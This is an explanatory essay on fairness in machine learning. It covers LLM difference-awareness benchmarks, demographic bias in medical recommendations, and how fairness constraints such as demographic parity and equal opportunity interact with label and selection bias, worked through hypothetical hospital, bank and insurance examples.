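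Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions with stated answers. In each set, half the questions call for distinguishing between groups and half for treating them alike. Four sets are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts or law. One question is whether a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews, which US law allows. The other four sets are normative, with answers that depend on values. One question there is whether an employer should make a special effort to recruit Black Americans to an occupation where they are underrepresented.

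The team used two scores. Let $A$ be the number of questions on which a model correctly singles out a group, and $N$ the number on which it singles one out when it should treat them alike. Then

$$\text{difference awareness}=\frac{A}{1000},\qquad \text{contextual awareness}=\frac{A}{A+N}.$$

A model that singles out the right group 600 times and wrongly distinguishes between groups 200 times scores 0.6 for difference awareness and 0.75 for the share of its distinctions that are correct. A model that always answers "no difference" scores zero for difference awareness, although it would get a perfect score on most older benchmarks.

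In late 2024 the team tested ten models. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, the two fairest on earlier benchmarks, scored at least 0.95 on those but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructing models to avoid bias nearly always lowered their difference awareness, even on factual questions. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was.

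The descriptive results are more informative, because a low score on them means the model got facts wrong. A low score on the normative questions may only mean that the model's answers reflect different values. Someone who opposes affirmative action would deliberately score low on the affirmative-action set, and Wang and colleagues accept that users may choose only the sets whose values they share. The scores also depend heavily on wording. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) tested Gemma 2 on the questions with 22 combinations of prompts, and the model's difference awareness on the affirmative-action set ranged from 0.02 to 0.83.

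Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Kimi-K2.6, on the four normative sets. Their method first asks the model whether the situation calls for treating groups differently, then has it use that judgement to answer the question. This gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

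The improvement is weaker evidence of a hidden ability than it appears. Half of the questions called for different treatment, but in the first step Llama-3-8B classified about 99 or 100 percent of all questions in every set that way. Difference awareness counts only the questions where a distinction is right, so a model can raise its score by distinguishing everywhere. Zhang and colleagues also found that, on two of the four sets, replacing the model's verdicts with correct or wrong ones changed its final answers little. The models also had to answer with a single letter and no explanation, which isn't how people normally use them.

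### Medical advice that changes with the patient's group

In medicine, models learn from text that includes discredited science. *Same child, different risk* cites a study in which four major commercial models repeated debunked claims about race. Researchers test whether such claims affect a model's advice by giving it the same case several times and changing only the description of the patient.

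*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, by Omar, Soffer and colleagues, tested whether models' medical recommendations change with the description of the patient. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the study gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. Patients with high incomes got more recommendations for advanced scans than patients with low or middle incomes. All nine models showed these patterns.

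The experiment shows that the description alone changed the advice, but it does not show which version was right. A difference can be justified, as when the hospital tests B first. However, the researchers found no support for these differences in clinical reasoning or guidelines, and the largest one is suspiciously large. Suppose 10 percent of one group's emergency patients and 5 percent of other emergency patients would benefit from a mental health assessment. A model that recommended it twice as often for the first group would reproduce the real difference, and one that recommended it six times as often would exaggerate it threefold.

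In the scan example, a model would be wrong to recommend scans at exactly the real rates. If richer patients get more scans because they can pay for them, those recommendations would be unbiased by the real-world definition, but the question was what the patient needs, and the clinical facts were the same in every version. The software that predicted spending instead of illness made a similar mistake.

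Models also differ from one another, which they wouldn't if they all reproduced the same reality. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models. Baichuan was more likely than Qwen and Ernie to underrepresent ethnic minorities in the cases it wrote for teaching medical students, while Qwen suggested that women needed less pain medication.

A test may miss a difference between groups because of how its prompts identify them. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) starts from an earlier study that found no effect when the prompt stated the patient's race and sex. It also uses prompts that give only a name, on the hypothesis that a name may trigger an association that an explicit label doesn't.

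Some differences in how a model treats demographic groups don't come from the text it first learned from. After a model learns to predict words, developers usually train it further to produce answers that a second program, the reward model, scores highly. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, found that this training improved answers overall but widened the gaps in quality between demographic groups. Their reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a White or male person.

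The team's remedy is to train on pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and to score the answers to both under the same prompt so that the reward model's own preference cancels out. They report that this reduced the unwanted differences without making the answers worse. Someone must first decide where a difference is unwanted, so Demir and colleagues labelled about 2,500 pairs under a policy they developed with experts. A patient's race is irrelevant to a question about a sprained ankle, but a doctor reinterpreting a kidney result from 2015 needs to know which version of the equation the laboratory used.

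## How the diagnosis changes the right intervention

If the hospital knows exactly what is wrong with its files, it can correct the risks in them with simple arithmetic, but each fault needs a different calculation. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, work out how two kinds of bias change the recorded figures. Wrong labels change the probability of an outcome. Selection by group and outcome multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. For group B, where the true risk is 20 percent,

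$$0.45\times 20\%=9\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.6}{0.225}\times\frac{20}{80}=\frac{40}{60}.$$

The first equation describes the missed diagnoses, and the second describes the clinic, which saw 60 percent of B's ill members and 22.5 percent of its healthy ones. The hospital can recover the true 20 percent by dividing the probability by 0.45 in the first case and the odds by 2.67 in the second. If it applied the first correction to complete and correct files, it would raise its estimate of B's risk from 20 to 44 percent.

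Developers rarely know these numbers. Most fairness methods instead require some quantity to be equal across groups. Engineers can impose this requirement on the data, during training or on the final decisions. Whether it helps depends on which kind of bias the data contain.

### Two criteria and 180 treatment places

Suppose the hospital has 180 places in a treatment programme. Demographic parity requires that the same share of each group gets a place. Equal opportunity requires that the same share of each group's ill members gets one. With $D=1$ for a person who gets a place and $y=1$ for a person who is ill, the two criteria are

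$$P(D=1\mid A)=P(D=1\mid B)\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(D=1\mid y=1,A)=P(D=1\mid y=1,B).$$

In the files with missed diagnoses, 90 people in each group have a diagnosis, and the hospital gives each of them a place. If the hospital later finds all 300 people who are ill, it could instead fill the 180 places by drawing lots among them.

| How the hospital fills the places | Places for A and B | Share of each group | Share of each group's ill |
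|---|---|---|---|
| By recorded diagnosis | 90 and 90 | 9% and 9% | 90% and 45% |
| By lot among all the ill (expected) | 60 and 120 | 6% and 12% | 60% and 60% |

The first method satisfies demographic parity but reaches only 45 percent of the ill people in group B. The second violates parity and gives ill people in both groups the same chance of a place. Checking equal opportunity on the original files wouldn't reveal the problem, because everyone with a diagnosis has a place, so both groups score 100 percent.

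Parity would do even more harm if the hospital had 300 places, enough for everyone who is ill. Each group would have 150 places, so 50 healthy members of A would get treatment they didn't need while 50 ill members of B went without.

Jones and colleagues suggest in *No Fair Lunch* that developers should favour measures such as equal opportunity when every cause of a group difference is fair, and measures such as demographic parity when some causes are unfair. This advice fails in the hospital example if it is applied to the causes of illness. Damp housing is an unfair cause, but demographic parity would still give B too few places. The advice works better when the unfair cause is an error in the records and the groups are really alike.

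### When a fairness constraint makes a model more accurate

A fairness constraint normally reduces accuracy, because it rules out some models that fit the data better. But if the data are wrong, fitting them better can make the model worse. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that in that case a constraint can help the learning algorithm find the best model.

A hypothetical bank has records of 1,000 male and 1,000 female borrowers. In each group, 500 people had strong financial files and 400 of them repaid, while 500 had weak files and 100 of them repaid. Clerks wrongly recorded a random 60 percent of the women who repaid as having defaulted. The records therefore show only 160 repayments among women with strong files and 40 among women with weak ones.

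| Rule | Errors according to the records | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Lend to men with strong files and to no women | 400 | 700 |
| Lend to everyone with a strong file | 580 | 400 |

Training a model only to fit the records produces the first rule. The bank then adds an equal opportunity constraint, checked on the same faulty records. The first rule violates it by approving 80 percent of the men recorded as repaying and none of the women. The bank could keep refusing all women only if it also refused all men, which would bring the recorded errors to 700. The second rule approves 80 percent of recorded repayers in both groups (400 of 500 men and 160 of 200 women). It has the fewest recorded errors of any rule that meets the constraint, so training now produces this rule, and the real errors fall from 700 to 400.

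This works because the clerks' errors were random. The 200 women whose repayments they recorded correctly are a fair sample of all 500 who repaid, so a check on those 200 gives the right answer for the rest.

Blum and Stangl also assume that the groups have equal base rates, that the best rule makes mistakes equally often in both, and that there is unlimited data. Under those conditions, equal opportunity finds the best rule whenever the disadvantaged group is at most a third of the population and that rule is wrong about fewer than a quarter of people. This holds even if the errors hit almost all of the group's positive labels. Equal base rates are plausible for some crimes, where different groups offend about equally often but the police arrest one group more. The hospital doesn't meet this condition, because B really is ill more often. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From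 Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other constraints, kinds of bias and distributions of data, but the best rule still has to be fair to begin with.

Reweighting the records can also correct for wrong labels or missing people, but it can fail when both occur together. In a case Blum and Stangl describe, a quarter of a group truly has the favourable outcome, say 250 people out of 1,000. Two thirds of the other 750 never enter the data, and half of the 250 get the wrong label. The data then contain 125 favourable outcomes among 500 people, which is still a quarter. A developer who compares that share with the other group's sees nothing to correct, just as the hospital saw nothing wrong with two recorded rates of 9 percent.

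### Parity on the wrong population

Demographic parity would also have worked for the bank, since half of the men and half of the women have strong files. Blum and Stangl call parity inadequate for both wrong labels and missing people. They are right about missing people, but the bank's figures are a counterexample for wrong labels.

Suppose that half of the people in each of two groups of 1,000 would repay a loan, and that a lender can tell exactly who. The data for one group omit half of those who would repay, which leaves 250 good borrowers and 500 bad ones. The correct rule approves a third of that group in the data and half of the other group. If the lender forces the approval rates to match at one half, it has to approve 375 people from the group with missing data, including 125 bad borrowers. The same rule would approve 625 of the 1,000 people in the full group, so the correction overshoots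 the intended rate of one half.

In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan found the same overshoot in simulations. When they removed favourable cases of one group from the training data, two methods that enforced parity on those data favoured that group over the other. A third method enforced parity on a large unlabelled sample of the real population and stayed close to parity however much they removed. The sample can be unlabelled because checking parity doesn't require outcomes. A lender, for example, can check whether it approves the same share of applicants from each group without knowing who repaid.

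Their main experiment concerned wrong labels. They used artificial data and records of US defendants, treating the recorded reoffending as true and then adding errors that depended on the defendant's group. Models closer to parity were often less accurate when measured against the faulty labels, but when measured against the true labels they were more accurate than a model trained without regard to fairness. Parity alone doesn't guarantee accuracy, because tossing a coin for each defendant also satisfies parity and predicts nothing.

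Both results assumed that the groups had equal base rates. When Wick and colleagues kept a real difference between the groups, imposing parity reduced accuracy at first and improved it only after they had corrupted enough labels. So a developer who sees a gap and imposes parity is assuming that most of the gap comes from label error.

### When removing group information can only hurt

Other methods are designed to hide the group from the model. In fair representation learning, one part of a model turns each person's data into a summary, called a representation, and another part makes predictions from it. Training forces the summary to contain no information about the group while keeping as much other information as possible.

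Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that fair representation learning can't be both *effective* and *harmless* if the model is used on people who resemble those in the training data. They call the method effective if it removes group information that an ordinary model would have used, and harmless if the summary it produces of each person's data still contains everything useful for predicting the label.

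1. An ordinary model uses group information only if it helps predict the label in the training data. So if the method is effective, group information is useful there.
2. If the method is harmless, group information must be useless where people apply the model, since otherwise removing it would lose something.
3. The same information can't be both useful and useless in one population, so the training data and the population where the model is used must differ.

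The first step assumes ideal training on unlimited data, in which a model picks up everything relevant and nothing else.

The hospital's files are complete and correct, so if nothing changes between training and use, removing information about the group makes the model less accurate. In the version with scans, 47 percent of A's members with a shadow are ill, compared with 67 percent of B's. A model that can't use the group gives both a risk of about 59 percent, which is too high for A and too low for B. The formal requirement is even stricter. Because 24 percent of B has a shadow and only 17 percent of A, the shadow itself reveals something about the group, and the engineers would have to blur the medical evidence too.

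The bank's figures fit both the theorem and the finding that fairness can improve accuracy, though the two seem to conflict. Without sex as an input, the model treats the 1,000 people with strong files as one group. The records show 560 of them repaying, so it approves them all. Errors measured against the records rise from 400 to 580, as the theorem predicts when the test data resemble the training data. Errors measured against actual repayment fall from 700 to 400, because sex helps predict what the clerks recorded but not who repays.

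The theorem applies when a developer believes the labels and expects the same pattern in future. Blum and Stangl, like Wick and colleagues, instead evaluate their models against the correct labels, some of which are wrong in the training data. A developer therefore has to decide whether to trust the test labels before choosing a method.

Under the theorem, removing group information can help when the populations differ, but it isn't guaranteed to. Jones and colleagues tested removal on five collections of medical images, in eleven combinations of a dataset and a characteristic such as age or sex. When training and test data came from the same source, accuracy after removal was about the same or lower for both groups in all eleven. They then damaged the training data for one group in three ways, by dropping cases, altering images or changing labels, and tested on undamaged data. Removal helped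 the affected group mainly when the images had been altered and a model could easily recognise the group. It gave little benefit when cases had been dropped or labels changed, and it made accuracy substantially worse for both groups where the group was hard to recognise, probably because the method removed signs of disease along with signs of group membership.

The earlier *No Fair Lunch*, by some of the same researchers, gave a more hopeful view of handling dropped cases, noting that one method had shown promise on benchmark datasets. The later experiments give a hospital little reason to try that method before collecting better data.

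### Matching the method to the bias

Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) first presented the program described earlier from Baumann's dissertation, which generates artificial data with chosen biases, in *Bias on Demand*. They also trained models on data with one bias at a time and compared three remedies: deleting the sensitive characteristic (blinding), enforcing demographic parity and enforcing equal opportunity. In their example, the feature is a test score for college admission and the label is loan repayment.

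| Bias in the data | Blinding | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real disadvantage, which the test score records correctly | No effect | Equal admission rates, but accuracy falls as the bias grows | Meets its own criterion without lowering overall accuracy |
| A test score that understates one group's skills | Creates unfairness and lowers accuracy | Leaves the groups about equal | Leaves the groups about equal |
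| A real disadvantage in repaying | Equal approval rates | Equal approval rates, but accuracy falls | Meets its own criterion |
| A repayment record that understates one group | Removes the bias | Removes the bias | Fails |

In this table, the effect of blinding a model to group membership depends on the source of the bias. Blinding does nothing when the test score already reflects the disadvantage. It does harm when the score understates one group's skills, because a model given group membership can learn to correct the score. It removes the bias when the label is wrong and the features are sound, as it did at the bank.

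The two rows about repayment are especially awkward for a developer, because both biases can produce the same recorded labels, and a bank has only those labels. Adriaensen and colleagues even merge the two biases into one setting in their own version of the program. The rows differ because the experimenters scored them against different labels. If women really repay less often, the recorded label is the right test, and parity lowers accuracy. If the records understate women's repayment, the hidden true label is the right test, and parity corrects the error.

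Blum and Stangl proved that equal opportunity can correct wrong labels, but it fails in the last row, probably because the errors fall on different people in the two papers. Baumann and colleagues lower every woman's score by the same amount, so only the women just above the cut-off lose their positive label.

In a small example, ten men have true scores from 1 to 10, as do ten women, and everyone with 6 or more repays. The records understate each woman's score by 2 points, so they show repayment only for women with true scores of 8, 9 and 10. A model that reproduces the records approves five men and three women. It satisfies equal opportunity as measured by the records, because it approves every recorded repayer in both groups, but it refuses two of the five women who would repay. The three recorded women are the strongest repayers, not a random sample. Parity would instead require the bank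 to approve the top five women, who are the five who would repay.

Parity succeeds here partly because of how the program works. Baumann and colleagues warn that it would work less well if the errors depended on other facts about each person. If clerks had been harsh only to women in one neighbourhood, a lender with equal approval rates could still unfairly reject those women and approve others who won't repay. Favier and colleagues similarly argue that, for the software that used medical costs in place of need, balancing the number of positive labels in each group isn't enough, because the correction also has to reach the right patients.

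### Equality by making people worse off

The hospital's original allocation reached 90 percent of A's ill and 45 percent of B's. Moving 30 places from A to B would achieve equal opportunity by reaching 60 percent of the ill in both groups. Taking 45 places from A and leaving them empty would help nobody, but it would satisfy the criterion equally well, because the allocation would then reach 45 percent of the ill in both groups.

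Researchers call the second kind of solution levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that many fairness measures lead to it, either by making every group worse off or by bringing better-served groups down to the level of the worst-served. Measures that only compare results between groups give no credit for improving anyone's results. The paper calls this "strict egalitarianism by default" and finds that researchers don't do the measurement or analysis needed to justify such losses. It proposes judging systems by the harms they cause instead.

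Jones and colleagues cite several evaluations on real data in which removing group information reduced performance for all groups. Their theorem helps explain this, because researchers usually split one dataset at random into training and test data, so the two are alike.

Some criteria, such as requiring approved borrowers to repay at the same rate in each group, lead to stranger results. According to Baumann and colleagues, the most profitable way for a lender to satisfy this rule can be to approve the lowest-scoring members of a smaller group and refuse its most promising ones, which lets the lender keep the best applicants from the larger group. Baumann reports in the dissertation that supposedly fair constraints can make some subgroups significantly worse off.

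A hospital can guard against levelling down by reporting how many ill people it reaches in each group as well as the gap between the groups. Moving places from A to B still takes treatment from 30 ill members of A, but the justification is that B's ill members have an equal claim to it. Leaving 45 places empty has no comparable justification.

### The same risk can help or harm

When the records are accurate, the dispute is often about how people use a prediction. The hospital uses B's 20 percent risk to test B first, but an insurer could use the same figure to charge B more. If treatment costs $10,000, the expected cost is $2,000 for a member of B and $1,000 for a member of A, so an insurer that priced by risk would charge each member of B $1,000 more for living in a damp house.

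Suppose an engineer tries to remove the disparity by changing the data until the model gives everybody a risk of 15 percent. The insurer would then charge everyone $1,500, saving B's members $500 each. But the hospital, with its cut-off of one in six, would stop testing B's members, which would harm them.

Predictions of hardship can also be used to support or punish people. Baumann helped Allegheny County in Pennsylvania build a system that uses such predictions to proactively offer people rental assistance. A landlord could use a similar prediction to turn those people away. The Austrian employment algorithm combined both uses, because a lower score could move a jobseeker into the group that received the most support, or past it into the group that received less.

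Which mistakes matter most also depends on whether a prediction brings help or a penalty. When it brings help, the people wronged by mistakes are mainly those who need help and don't get it, so equal opportunity is a natural check. When it brings a penalty, a developer should also compare how often the model flags innocent people in each group. A fraud model that finds 80 percent of the cheats in both groups satisfies equal opportunity even if it flags 1 percent of honest people in one group and 10 percent in the other.

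### Change the data, the decision or the cause

Danks and London's proposal to train on data that show a desired distribution suits records of past care but not records of illness. If someone alters illness records, the error affects every later user of the model, and users who don't know about the change can't correct for it.

Changing the decision rule leaves the predictions accurate. The insurer can charge everyone $1,500 and still use the true risks to decide how much to set aside for claims in each part of town. The hospital can use the same risks to decide whom to test. Anyone can see that the rule charges A's members $500 more than their expected cost. If insurance is voluntary, some of them may leave, so the rule may need a law that binds every insurer.

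For yes-or-no decisions, the change often means setting a separate cut-off for each group. Baumann and colleagues cite proofs that this is the best way to meet demographic parity or equal opportunity, given a model's scores. Separate cut-offs make the preference explicit, but they require knowing each person's group and may conflict with laws against treating people differently by race or sex.

Danks and London's *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* also suggests remedies outside the model, such as restricting where people use a system or having its users compensate for a known bias by not acting on its output alone. The hospital could share its model with other clinics and refuse to license it to insurers. A restriction like this suits reflected inequality well because it blocks the harmful use without making the model less useful for the helpful one.

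Sometimes the right restriction is not to deploy the model. The Dutch tax administration used one to select recipients of childcare benefits for fraud audits. As Favier and colleagues recount, thousands of parents faced false accusations and demands to return their benefits, and people without Dutch nationality were disproportionately affected. A false accusation can ruin a family. The data relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have been more willing to report foreigners, and it couldn't show how common fraud was among people nobody reported. Without a random sample of audits to check the model against, the administration could not have known whether its risk scores were right, whatever fairness constraint it applied.

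The harm done by refusing to deploy a model depends on what replaces it. If the hospital dropped its accurate model and tested whoever asked for an appointment, it would mostly reach people who can easily get to a doctor, and B would again be at a disadvantage. A landlord who gives up a model may go back to refusing B's members on a hunch.

None of these measures reduces the damp in the houses. If the damp causes all of B's excess, repairs would eventually lower B's rate from 20 to 10 percent and prevent about 100 cases in a group of 1,000, whereas testing only finds cases that have already occurred. But repairs take time and may not cure people who are already ill, so the town has reason to both repair and test. It can use the accurate model to decide which streets to repair first, though the hospital would have to retrain the model as the houses improved.

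### An ideal world as the target

In several of these methods, the developer describes a just state of affairs, measures how far the data or the model departs from it, and tries to close the gap. Favier and colleagues assume an unseen "fair world" and judge a model by how accurate it would be there. *No Fair Lunch* similarly describes a hypothetical dataset without the unfair causes.

The philosopher Sina Fazelpour and the computer scientist Zachary Lipton criticised this approach in 2020, drawing on a debate in political philosophy between ideal and non-ideal theory. Ideal theory describes a perfectly just society, while non-ideal theory concerns what particular people should do about existing injustices. Fazelpour and Lipton argue that much work on fair machine learning applies ideal theory naively, counting a smaller gap between the real world and the ideal as an improvement regardless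 of how the gap arose, who is responsible for it or what the proposed change would do.

All three omissions matter in the hospital example. A model that predicts 10 percent for B matches the ideal town but leaves the hospital short of tests in the real town. We also can't learn from the ideal that damp caused the difference, or whether the hospital, the landlords or the town should pay for repairs.

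The criticism is weaker when the labels are wrong. At the bank, the "fair world" in which men and women repay equally often is the real world, and only the clerks' records are wrong, so developers who aim for the fair world are also aiming for the truth. The method causes trouble when developers apply it to reflected inequality, where the fair world doesn't exist yet and people have to make decisions in the present one.

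A description of the town as it would be if it were just can show how much illness repairs would prevent, but not how many tests the hospital should order this year.
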